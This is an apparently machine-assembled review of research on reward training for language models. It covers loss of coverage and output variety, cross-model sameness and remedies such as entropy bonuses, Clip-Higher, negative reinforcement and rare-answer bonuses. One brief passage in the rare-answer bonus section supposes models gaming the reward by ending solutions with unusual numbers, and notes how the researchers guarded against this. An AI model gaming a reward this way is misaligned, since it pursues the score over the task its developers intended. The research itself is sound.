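Whether reward training expands the set of problems a model can solve seems to depend on whether the model practices combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained an 8B model on two-part problems in which the second part requires the answer to the first. The model averaged 73.7 percent on three-part problems, compared with 46.4 percent after ordinary reward training. These are average scores rather than coverage, so the model may already have been able to solve the three-part problems occasionally.

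Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, found that a model may need some practice combining skills before reward training begins. They gave a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic problems in which arbitrary symbols stood for the numbers. When its worked examples included two-part problems, reward training improved its performance on problems with three to five parts. Without them, reward training brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills.

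In their main experiment, some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The model could reason forward through the operations, which suits the first kind, or backward, which suits the second. The researchers controlled which methods it saw in the worked examples and then trained it by reward on longer problems:

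| Methods in the worked examples | Accuracy before reward training | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model that could already use both methods quickly learned to apply each to the right kind of problem. The forward-only model never developed backward reasoning, and its accuracy at finding starting numbers rose only from 10.7 to 11.0 percent.

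One of their side experiments bears on the prediction that larger updates leave more runs with an inferior method. At five times the usual learning rate, models that knew both methods ended with a reward of only 51 to 54 percent in three of four setups, close to what models with only one method achieved. At the usual rate, they reached 96 to 98 percent. The models that knew both methods may have committed to one too early, but training may also have been unstable, since one backward-only run at the higher rate fell to 14 percent.

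The best evidence that reward training can widen the set of problems a model solves comes from *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* (2026), which used puzzles about rewriting strings of symbols. The researchers knew exactly what the model had seen in pretraining and could check every step, so lucky guesses were not a problem. After training with a reward only for the final answer, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. It is hard to explain this result as easy successes becoming more frequent, although the model had already learned the individual rewriting steps.

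### Open problems in mathematics

Leading AI systems have recently solved open problems in mathematics. They could not have memorized these solutions, so a base model is clearly not limited to what people have already worked out. But the base model might still have found a result that is new to mathematics if given a billion attempts.

Settling this would require pass@k for the same model before and after reward training. The companies behind the leading closed models don't release their base models or publish such comparisons. They are known to use reward training on a large scale, and OpenAI's o1 was an early example. But a system's success in finding a proof may also come from better pretraining, search, tools or many agents working together, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed.

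Long proofs also make the distinction between reliability and new ability less useful. Suppose a proof needs 100 steps and the model gets each one right 80 percent of the time. It would complete the proof about once in 5 billion attempts. If training raised its accuracy to 99 percent per step, it would succeed 37 percent of the time. The model could already do each step, but it could now complete a proof that had been practically impossible for it. Coverage is therefore more likely to grow on long tasks than on the short problems that most of these studies use.

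### When coverage shrinks, holds or grows

Coverage tends to shrink when training continues on a fixed set of problems after most of the gains have come. Yue and colleagues tracked a 7B model on 821 problems that it did not train on:

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 and lowered coverage by less than a point. The next 300 raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4. Wu, Xuan and colleagues saw a similar decline in a 1.5B model, whose pass@256 on a set of olympiad problems fell from 88.0 to 79.7 percent over 300 steps. On two other benchmarks, the model's coverage rose slightly at first and then fell below its starting level.

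Training only on easy problems can also make a model less accurate on harder ones. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues trained their forward-only model on short problems like those in its worked examples, its accuracy on longer problems fell from 57 to 48 percent.

A model can keep a rarely used method if some training problems still require it. In another experiment, forward reasoning suited 90 percent of the problems and backward reasoning only 10 percent. The model used the two methods in about those proportions and was almost always right. This suggests that frequent success with one method is not enough to eliminate another. The risk is probably greater when the common method works passably on every problem, because then the model never needs the other one.

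Coverage can grow when a model gets help with problems slightly too hard for it. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than 1 percent of groups of eight attempts will include a success, so the model rarely learns from that problem in ordinary training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts per problem to find the limit of each model's ability. A stronger model then wrote solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and the weaker model learned from these before reward training continued. The researchers did this three times.

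Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary reward training lowered average pass@256 by 0.5 points, while this approach raised it by 9.8. A little practice with a better solution method made it worth using, as a theory of competency traps would predict. But some of these models may never have known the method, in which case they could not have been neglecting it. Because the stronger model supplied the first successes, the result shows that reward training can build on a new method but doesn't show that it can find one unaided.

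## Sameness in the open-ended writing of released models

A request for a joke or a story has many good answers, so a model that gives nearly everyone the same one has lost variety, even if that answer is excellent. In 2023, Robert Kirk and colleagues gave early evidence that RLHF reduces variety. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, and found that RLHF helped models handle new kinds of input but made their summaries less varied. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* points out that the same study found no meaningful difference in variety when models followed general instructions.

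Most later studies measure finished chatbots. They show how alike the answers are, but say much less about how they became so.

### Repetition within one model

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models the same 1,100 prompts, ten times each. They wrote 100 of the prompts themselves, such as "Tell me a riddle," and took the rest from real conversations with ChatGPT. Two answers counted as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other, so a story retold with new character names did not count as different. They used a small classifier to judge whether answers were different, and it agreed with human judgment on 79 percent of test pairs.

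They also scored each model's usefulness out of 10 by adding up the quality of its answers, leaving out repeats and giving later answers less weight.

| Model | Different answers out of 10 | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

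The smallest models gave the most varied answers. The 1B Llama model gained little from this variety because many of its answers were poor, but the 2B Gemma model had the highest usefulness score of all 20 models.

When asked for the best car to buy in 2023, GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. Eight of the paper's authors each named a different car. But each of them would probably name the same car if asked again, so whether GPT-4o is too uniform depends on whether it is compared with one person or a crowd. Consistency may be a virtue in advice about cars, but for stories and jokes a crowd seems the better standard, because one model writes for very many people.

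### Likeness across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, looked for repetition within and between models. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted the answers to embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were on a scale where 1 means identical.

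When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most compared it to a river.

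Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these similarity scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are only about 0.1. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that gave different ideas for the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically scored about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent scored above 0.8. A high score can therefore just mean that both answers are short English metaphors about time. Pairs in the original study still scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the convergence is real.

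Newer models don't seem to be more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues collected metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity within models of 0.805, in line with the earlier result. For the metaphors about time, they had another model, Claude Fable 5, record what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the 750 answers. It appeared in 85.1 percent of the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, so two of these picked at random would have about a 72 percent chance of both using a river. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so this example shows more sameness than most of the others would.

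Neither study compares the models with people. Writers have likened time to a river since Heraclitus, so a group of people might do so as often as the models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect a human baseline by paying people online for answers, but did not use the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

Competency traps don't easily explain why different models write alike. If each model had become stuck on whatever happened to succeed early in its own training, the models should have settled on different metaphors. Instead, many settled on the river, which suggests a common cause. The obvious candidate is pretraining on much the same human writing. Jiang and colleagues also suggest shared data pipelines and training on text from other models, but they couldn't test either idea because developers keep their data private. A feedback loop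 could still have strengthened a preference that all the models started with.

### A taste for familiar text

Human raters may share a preference too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people tend to rate familiar-sounding text more highly, whatever its other merits, and call this typicality bias. They model the reward as

reward = true quality + α × log(probability under the reference model)

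where α is the strength of the bias. The reference model's probability serves as a measure of how typical a text is.

Under a KL penalty of strength β, two answers with equal rewards keep the odds they had in the reference model. The bias breaks the tie between equally good answers, because the more typical one earns a higher reward. The best policy then raises the original odds to the power

γ = 1 + α/β

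Suppose two jokes are equally funny, and the reference model tells the first six times as often as the second. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the odds become 36 to 1. If α is four times β, the odds become almost 7,800 to 1, and the tuned model almost never tells the second joke.

To test whether raters have this bias, Zhang, Yu and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but their overall helpfulness ratings could differ. Answers that were more probable under a base model tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

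This is good evidence that raters favor predictable text, but weaker evidence that they are wrong to do so, because predictable text may also be clearer or better organized. If it is, part of α measures a real merit. The estimates also can't be used to predict how uniform a trained model will become, because they use log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer.

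Reward models may add preferences that people don't share. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and found that reward model scores tracked the average rating less well among answers that people liked about equally. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since answers with nearly equal ratings are hard to rank. But training still favors the answer with the higher reward score, even when people like both equally.

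### Asking for several answers

As a remedy, *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking a model for several answers with their probabilities, for example five jokes about coffee and how likely each one is. In creative writing, this produced answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as direct requests did, recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, and raised human ratings by 25.7 percent. When asked directly to name a US state, models mostly chose a few such as California and Texas. The probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet listed for all 50 states were close to each state's frequency in a large collection of pretraining text.

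Asking for probabilities may not be necessary. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with a plain request for all the answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o found 92.8 percent of the possible answers after the plain request and 87.2 percent when it also had to give probabilities. An 8B Llama model found 92.4 and 93.8 percent, respectively. Repeatedly asking for a different answer also works. In *NoveltyBench*, three leading models roughly matched the variety of the eight human writers when asked this way with their earlier answers left in the conversation.

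Rewording a request for a single answer adds less variety. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 percent, but the number of different ideas did not rise significantly.

These results suggest that the models can still produce many of the missing answers. A model in a competency trap would lack practice with the alternatives and do them badly at first, but these models produce good ones as soon as the prompt is changed. Asking for a list still doesn't fully solve the problem, because a thousand people who each ask for five jokes could all get the same five.

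### Which stage of training removes variety

Comparisons of released chatbots can't show how much each of these causes contributes, because the models differ in data, size and training method at once, and the companies behind the leading ones don't release intermediate checkpoints. Olmo 3, a family of open models, includes a checkpoint from each training stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 of its 7B checkpoints on 15 sets of tasks, including stories, summaries, mathematics and programming.

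They followed three lines of training from one base model. The Think line began by imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other language models. The Instruct line started from the resulting checkpoint and imitated answers from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model, and finally RLVR. The RL-Zero line went straight from the base model to RLVR.

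The table shows how each stage changed the variety of meaning in the answers, in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Line | Imitation | DPO | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Most of the Think line's loss of variety came before any RL. The Instruct line inherited that loss but regained some variety, since its checkpoint after imitation was 38 points below the base model rather than 62. So training on broader examples can restore variety.

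Imitation doesn't have to make a model uniform. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* trained four models on people's answers to social surveys. Three were markedly too uniform at first, but with enough examples all four came close to the variety of the human answers. Olmo's Think line had only two teachers, both language models. One of them, DeepSeek-R1, was itself trained with RL, so some of the variety that Olmo lost through imitation may have disappeared earlier, during its teachers' RL training.

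The small losses from RLVR are also weak evidence about RLHF. The RLVR stage rewarded things like correct answers and working programs, so it did not push the models to write stories differently. The RL-Zero models kept practically all of the base model's variety in fiction, but a language model acting as judge preferred their stories only about half the time. It preferred the finished Think and Instruct models' stories more than 97 percent of the time. Those stories had become much more alike, with 16 of them equivalent to about 2.6 distinct stories, down from 6.9. The Think model's vocabulary became more varied over the same training, so a count of different words would have missed the change.

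The order of the stages also matters. DPO removed 23 points in the Instruct line and only 4 in the Think line, probably because the Think line had little variety left to lose. The two lines used the same methods on different data, but they also started from different checkpoints, so Karouzos and colleagues' figures don't isolate the effect of the data. Results also differ between model families. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues found that the templates used to separate a user's turn from the model's make open-ended answers more alike, and that sampling at a high temperature does not undo this.

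The evidence therefore doesn't point to a single cause. For Olmo 3, the narrow set of teachers was probably the largest cause, and the RL update was a minor one. The relative importance of these causes could easily be different for models whose developers rely heavily on human preferences.

### A reward for goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) draws on information unavailable to outsiders to give an unusually specific account of how a reward spread a verbal habit. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175 percent more common in ChatGPT's answers. By GPT-5.4, an optional "Nerdy" personality produced only 2.5 percent of all responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times the rate per response of the other settings.

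OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, this reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only in the Nerdy setting, but during training the words also became more common outside that setting, by nearly the same proportion.

Habits can also enter the training data of later models through model-written answers. OpenAI found many references to goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, so the reward, the examples or both could be responsible. OpenAI does not describe a training run that changed only one of them.

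A habit can pass from one model to the next through training examples, somewhat as newcomers in March's organizations learn the official beliefs from a code that earlier members shaped. This makes the habit harder to remove, because the examples remain after the reward is dropped. OpenAI removed the reward and also filtered creature words out of its training data.

However, the goblins spread because the reward favored them, not because of a competency trap. Other metaphors would have scored lower even if the model had practiced them. Similarly, if a reward model favors the most familiar joke, training pushes the language model toward sameness, and more exploration would only get it there sooner.

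## Remedies that change the training update

More exploration might help when the reward is right but training reduces the use of a good method too soon. It doesn't help when the reward favors sameness. In the earlier worked example, a model that initially succeeded 5 percent of the time with a promising new method nearly stopped trying it, and the new method took about a million steps to catch up with the old one. If the model had kept using the new method in 5 percent of its attempts, about 530 steps would have been enough, and accuracy would initially have fallen by less than 3 points.

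A training program usually can't enforce such a minimum because it has no way to identify which tokens belong to which method. Researchers instead adjust how much each token or answer changes the policy, hoping to preserve rare good methods along with other rare outputs.

### Entropy bonuses

The oldest remedy adds α × entropy to the quantity that training maximizes. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *STARE*, derive a formula that gives its effect on each option. Per unit of α, the bonus changes an option's logit by

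probability × (surprisal − entropy)

where surprisal is −log probability. Options that are rarer than average gain, and common ones lose. In the earlier example, methods A and B are always right and have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, while C is always wrong and has a probability of 0.3. The bonus pushes A down by 0.23 and raises B by 0.14 and C by 0.09. With α at 0.4, the reward and the bonus together would raise A and B equally, so B would stop losing ground to A. But the bonus would also cancel about a sixth of the push against C. It responds only to rarity, and at most points in an answer, most of the rare tokens in a model's vocabulary are wrong.

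The coefficient α is hard to set. Jin and colleagues note that a large α makes entropy rise rapidly and a small one has no effect. Verma tried a bonus in two successive versions of the search agent and concluded that no setting was stable. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) gives 0.001 as the default, while Xu and colleagues used 0.01. In their run, entropy grew out of control after about 400 steps and the answers became much longer. Average accuracy was 2.3 points higher than with plain GRPO, but pass@32 on AIME 2024 was almost 10 points lower, at 50.1 percent.

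Even a well-behaved bonus may achieve little. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained with a bonus scored about the same as a GRPO model at every number of attempts from 1 to 256. However, Jin and colleagues found that GRPO made their model more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones, and that a bonus reduced this overconfidence.

Their adjustable bonus kept entropy near its starting level without hurting accuracy, and it doesn't require choosing a fixed α. The program raises α a little at each step while entropy is below a target and lowers it otherwise, and it applies the bonus only while entropy is below the target.

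### A higher ceiling for rare tokens

The usual 20 percent clipping limit lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to about 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 can become almost certain. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the limit to 28 percent, a change called Clip-Higher.

The rare token can then reach 0.0128. The difference is tiny for one batch, but it compounds. If the token rose as far as possible every time, it would need 22 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old limit and 16 under the new one. In practice it would take longer, because a group of 16 answers has only a 15 percent chance of including a token with a probability of 0.01. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 20 percent, because loosening it would let training push rare tokens toward zero.

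Clip-Higher raised entropy in DAPO's runs, but accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 36 to 38 percent, a gain of about half a problem out of 30. All of DAPO's changes together raised a 32B model's accuracy from 30 to 50 percent. The largest single gain, 8 points, came from replacing questions on which the model's sampled answers were all right or all wrong, since these give GRPO no training signal.

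The wider limit also has no effect if the program makes only one update per batch, because no probability has changed yet when the program computes that update. Higher entropy from clipping doesn't mean the model has found anything useful. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy* reports the same kind of entropy shifts with random rewards.

### Restraining a few tokens

Cui and colleagues' two methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens whose updates would lower entropy most. They give each token a score:

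(log probability − batch average) × (advantage − batch average)

If the average log probability is −0.4 and two of eight answers are right, the advantages are +1.73 for right answers and −0.58 for wrong ones. A token with a probability of 0.9 in a right answer then scores +0.5, and a token with a probability of 0.01 in a wrong answer scores +2.4. Both updates would lower entropy. A token with a probability of 0.01 in a right answer scores −7.3, so the methods don't restrict the update that raises its probability.

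*Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes Clip-Cov as dropping a random selection of high-scoring tokens from the update, and KL-Cov as penalizing changes to the policy on the highest-scoring tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* applies the KL-Cov penalty to only two tokens in every 10,000.

Both methods depend on a mixture of successes and failures. In the Clip-Cov run that Yu and colleagues saw collapse, most updates came from groups that failed entirely, which left Clip-Cov no tokens to restrain. The variety these methods add can also be worthless. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) found that KL-Cov produced more malformed answers during training than GRPO, and about the same share of incorrect ones. The paper's own method varies the model's weights instead of its token choices, and two versions consistently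 produced fewer malformed and fewer incorrect answers than GRPO.

### Learning from failures alone

GRPO learns from successes and failures together. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B either on its right answers alone, with a reward of +1, or on its wrong answers alone, with a reward of −1. Another method, W-REINFORCE, used both but gave successes a tenth as much weight as failures.

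| Training | MATH pass@1 | MATH pass@256 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Successes only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Failures only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| W-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

On MATH, training on failures kept all of the base model's coverage and gained almost as much accuracy as GRPO, while training on successes reduced coverage by 5.7 points. The AIME results are less reliable because each problem accounts for 3.3 points of the score.

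Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at how training on a single sampled token changes the probabilities of the others. Rewarding the token lowers the probability of every alternative, including good ones. Penalizing it raises the alternatives in proportion to the probabilities they already had, so the model's existing knowledge guides the search, which an entropy bonus doesn't allow. Once the model stops failing at a problem, training on failures no longer updates the model on that problem.

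This explanation is incomplete. The chances of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so raising one is the same as lowering the other. If training could average over every possible answer, the two methods would make identical updates, and B would become less likely relative to A under both. The difference must come from practical details of training, mainly the use of a limited sample of answers.

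Suppose a model already solves a problem every time, using method A for 86 percent of its answers and method B for the rest. Training on failures changes nothing because there are none, while training on successes keeps pushing the model toward whichever method it samples. These pushes cancel on average, but they cause the entropy-lowering drift that *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* describes. Much of the damage from rewarding success may therefore happen after the model has learned to solve the problem reliably.

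Qwen3-4B scores 94.5 percent on MATH in its thinking mode. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained it with that mode switched off. Training on failures raised its score to 94.0 percent and GRPO raised it to 93.9, but training on successes brought no improvement. Rewarding the model's usual way of answering evidently kept it from using a better one. The experiment comes close to testing for a competency trap, but this wasn't one, because the better way needed no practice and ordinary GRPO found it without any remedy.

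Training on failures raises the probability of each alternative in proportion to its current value, so a method the model almost never uses gains almost nothing. Zhu and colleagues recommend W-REINFORCE for models that already have strong knowledge of the subject. When Li and colleagues tried W-REINFORCE on a 4B Qwen3 model, it did slightly worse than GRPO on both accuracy and pass@32.

### Steering entropy

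Several methods from 2026 measure entropy during training and correct it. Xu and colleagues estimate whether each token's update will raise or lower entropy. If the decreases add up to D and the increases to U, they compute

λ = (D − U) / (D + U)

and multiply the entropy-raising updates by 1 + λ and the entropy-lowering ones by 1 − λ. With D at 3 and U at 1, λ is 0.5 and both sides come to 1.5.

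In their runs λ averaged only about 0.001, so the decreases outweighed the increases by roughly 0.2 percent. Luo and colleagues' analysis suggests that the gap is so small because the two effects would cancel exactly over the policy's own samples if rewards were unrelated to the model's choice of tokens. Entropy collapse comes from a small imbalance repeated over many updates, so a slight reweighting can reverse it.

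Luo and colleagues also describe how the imbalance reinforces itself: as entropy falls, the model samples fewer surprising tokens, so it gets fewer of the updates that could raise entropy again. Their method, STARE, gives extra weight to the most surprising tokens in above-average answers, but only while entropy is below a target. On AIME 2024 and 2025, it beat DAPO and other baselines by 4 to 8 percent in average accuracy.

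Li and colleagues' schedule, which lowers entropy slowly by leaving out some answers, also improved coverage. Pass@32 on AIME 2025 was 46.7 percent (14 problems), compared with 40.0 percent (12 problems) with plain GRPO.

Too much entropy is also harmful. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) filtered out updates that would change entropy too much in either direction. When the filter let through more of the updates that raise entropy, reward collapsed after about 700 steps. When it removed more of the updates that lower entropy, reward collapsed after about 150 steps. These collapses resemble Levinthal and March's failure trap.

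A single entropy target may also be wrong for most problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that a model should become more certain on easy problems and stay uncertain on those at the edge of its ability. *EXPO* (2026) adjusts the KL penalty to the model's competence and picks more questions of medium difficulty. An 8B model trained this way scored 1.15 points higher on pass@1 and 2.66 points higher on pass@32 than with GRPO, though the choice of questions may account for part of the gain.

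*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* proposes a conditional KL penalty meant to preserve only the variety among right answers. It penalizes changes in how the model divides probability among those answers, but not changes in how often the model is right. Suppose training has made one right answer, A, three times as likely as in the reference model and another, B, half as likely. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 1.10 and −0.69, which average 0.20. A is 0.90 above that average and B is 0.90 below it, so A gets a penalty of 0.90 and B a bonus of 0.90, each multiplied by the penalty's strength.

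In runs with a 1.7B model, this penalty gave higher pass@k than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength. A model trained with no penalty was more accurate on problems like those in training, but its pass@k collapsed on much harder ones. However, the correction needs at least two right answers in a group, so it can't restore a method that the model no longer samples.

### Accuracy or coverage

Two teams each compared several of these remedies under the same conditions. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B. The table averages the scores they published for each benchmark.

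| Method | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@32 | 4B accuracy | 4B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 71.1 | 47.2 | 74.0 |
| Entropy bonus | 47.8 | 66.6 | 47.0 | 71.9 |
| Clip-Higher | 49.8 | 70.7 | 47.4 | 75.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 50.7 | 72.4 | 48.2 | 71.7 |
| KL-Cov | 50.5 | 72.4 | – | – |
| W-REINFORCE | – | – | 46.6 | 73.6 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 72.7 | – | – |
| The team's own entropy control | 52.4 | 73.9 | 53.0 | 78.2 |

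(Li and colleagues print 53.5 for their own method's accuracy, but its three scores average 53.0.)

For the 7B model, the older remedies improved accuracy much more than coverage. Clip-Higher lowered pass@32 for the 7B model and raised it for the 4B model, while Clip-Cov did the opposite. Some of this is noise, since a single AIME problem moves the 4B average by more than a point. The entropy bonus lowered coverage in both comparisons, although it is meant to increase variety.

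Only entropy control improved both measures in both comparisons, but each team was testing its own method. Xu and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of runs that fluctuate. Their method gained 2.3 points of accuracy and 1.2 points of pass@32 over GRPO with one update per batch, which is the fairest baseline because their method also updates once per batch.

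These coverage gains are measured against GRPO, so they don't show that a remedy preserved everything the base model could do. Zhu and colleagues also compared with the base model, and their result on MATH is the best evidence that changing the update can raise accuracy without reducing coverage.

### Temperature, group size and learning rate

Developers can also keep the same update rule and change how the model samples or how far training moves it. Raising the sampling temperature makes rare tokens more common. If the temperature rose from 1 to 1.2, a method with a 1 percent chance against a single alternative would have a 2.1 percent chance, and its chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight samples would rise from 8 to 16 percent.

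But raising the temperature affects every token. Suppose an answer has 1,000 tokens, and at a temperature of 1 each has a 0.1 percent chance of being an error that ruins the answer. The answer succeeds 37 percent of the time at that temperature and about 4 percent of the time at 1.2. For long answers, a higher temperature would probably produce many more failures than new methods.

Larger groups avoid this drawback but take more computing. In Plyusov and colleagues' runs, groups of 32 gave better accuracy and coverage than groups of 8, though groups of 2 kept the most coverage. Larger groups also reduce the random drift. The drift's effect on entropy depends on the variance of the updates, so using four times as many answers should cut that effect to about a quarter. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* found that subtracting an expected reward, which also reduces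 this variance, slowed the fall in entropy while training reward ended up similar.

A smaller learning rate should help in the same way. Halving it cuts the drift's effect per update to a quarter but doubles the number of updates needed, so the total effect falls by about half. A smaller rate wouldn't stop B from losing probability to A under the ordinary gradient, which doesn't depend on sampling noise.

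A direct test would be to train copies of one model at several learning rates until they earned the same training reward, then compare their coverage, but none of these trials did that. Jin and colleagues came close by varying the number of updates per batch. Coverage fell as updates increased, while accuracy rose slightly. When Xu and colleagues made one update per batch instead of their usual eight, the model moved roughly a third as far, despite a higher learning rate. Accuracy and coverage were both better, though entropy collapsed just as fast. With one update, the model also learned only from fresh answers, and that, rather than the smaller movement, may be why it did better.

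March's best results combined members who learned slowly from the organizational code with a code that learned quickly from them. A language model uses the same weights to produce answers and to learn from them, so a smaller learning rate slows both kinds of learning, whereas March's slow socialization slows only the members.

By Jo's formula, when one member holds a true belief and both learning rates are 0.5, the belief spreads with probability 0.67. Lowering only the members' rate to 0.1 raises that probability to 0.91. Lowering the code's rate to 0.1 as well reduces it to 0.53, below the original 0.67. A smaller learning rate in model training may still preserve variety by reducing noise, but March's result gives no reason to expect this.

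## Remedies that change the reward or the population of models

Developers can give unusual answers a higher reward. Without this change, a correct answer that the model finds once in a thousand attempts receives no more reward than its usual correct answer, and a smaller learning rate or another change to the update does not alter that. Developers can also train several models, in the hope that each keeps some kinds of answers that the others lose.

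### Bonuses for rare answers

A mathematics question has countless possible solutions but few plausible final answers. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that their models gave fewer than 50 different final answers per question on average, even over a large number of attempts. They therefore counted how often each answer to a question had come up and added a bonus to its advantage:

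bonus = c / √(number of times seen)

They set c at 0.1 for a Llama model and 0.2 for a Qwen model. An answer's hundredth appearance earns a tenth of the bonus its first appearance earned. They applied the update to the reasoning but not to the final answer, to keep the models from collecting bonuses by ending solutions with unusual numbers.

With this bonus, the models solved more of the training questions but didn't consistently do better on new ones. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus sent the models back to wrong answers too often. Such bonuses suit problems like Denrell's, where results are noisy and an option that once did badly may still be good, but a final answer that was wrong once will always be wrong. They improved the bonus by subtracting a constant from it. With a constant of 0.5, the bonus is positive for an answer's first three appearances and negative from the fifth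 onward. Another version ignores earlier appearances and penalizes each answer according to how many others in its group are the same.

The table shows average scores on four sets of competition problems at the end of training on 3,840 questions, averaged over three runs.

| Reward | Llama 8B pass@1 | Llama 8B pass@32 | Qwen 7B pass@1 | Qwen 7B pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only (GRPO) | 19.6 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 58.0 |
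| With rare-answer bonus | 20.8 | 38.8 | 39.2 | 58.0 |
| With bonus minus a constant | 24.2 | 39.3 | 41.9 | 58.9 |
| With penalty for repeats | 22.7 | 41.0 | 41.2 | 59.4 |

Much of the gain in coverage comes from reducing the loss late in a long run. Under plain GRPO, the Llama model's pass@32 peaked at 47.4 percent and then fell to 36.2 percent, so stopping early might have kept more coverage than any of the bonuses did.

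These runs also show that a loss of variety can spread from one question to another. The trained models gave fewer different answers to unsolved questions than the base models did in the same number of attempts, even though GRPO gets no reward signal from a question that the model has never solved. The members in March's model can change one belief without affecting the rest, but a language model can't change its answers to one question in isolation, because it uses the same weights for all of them.

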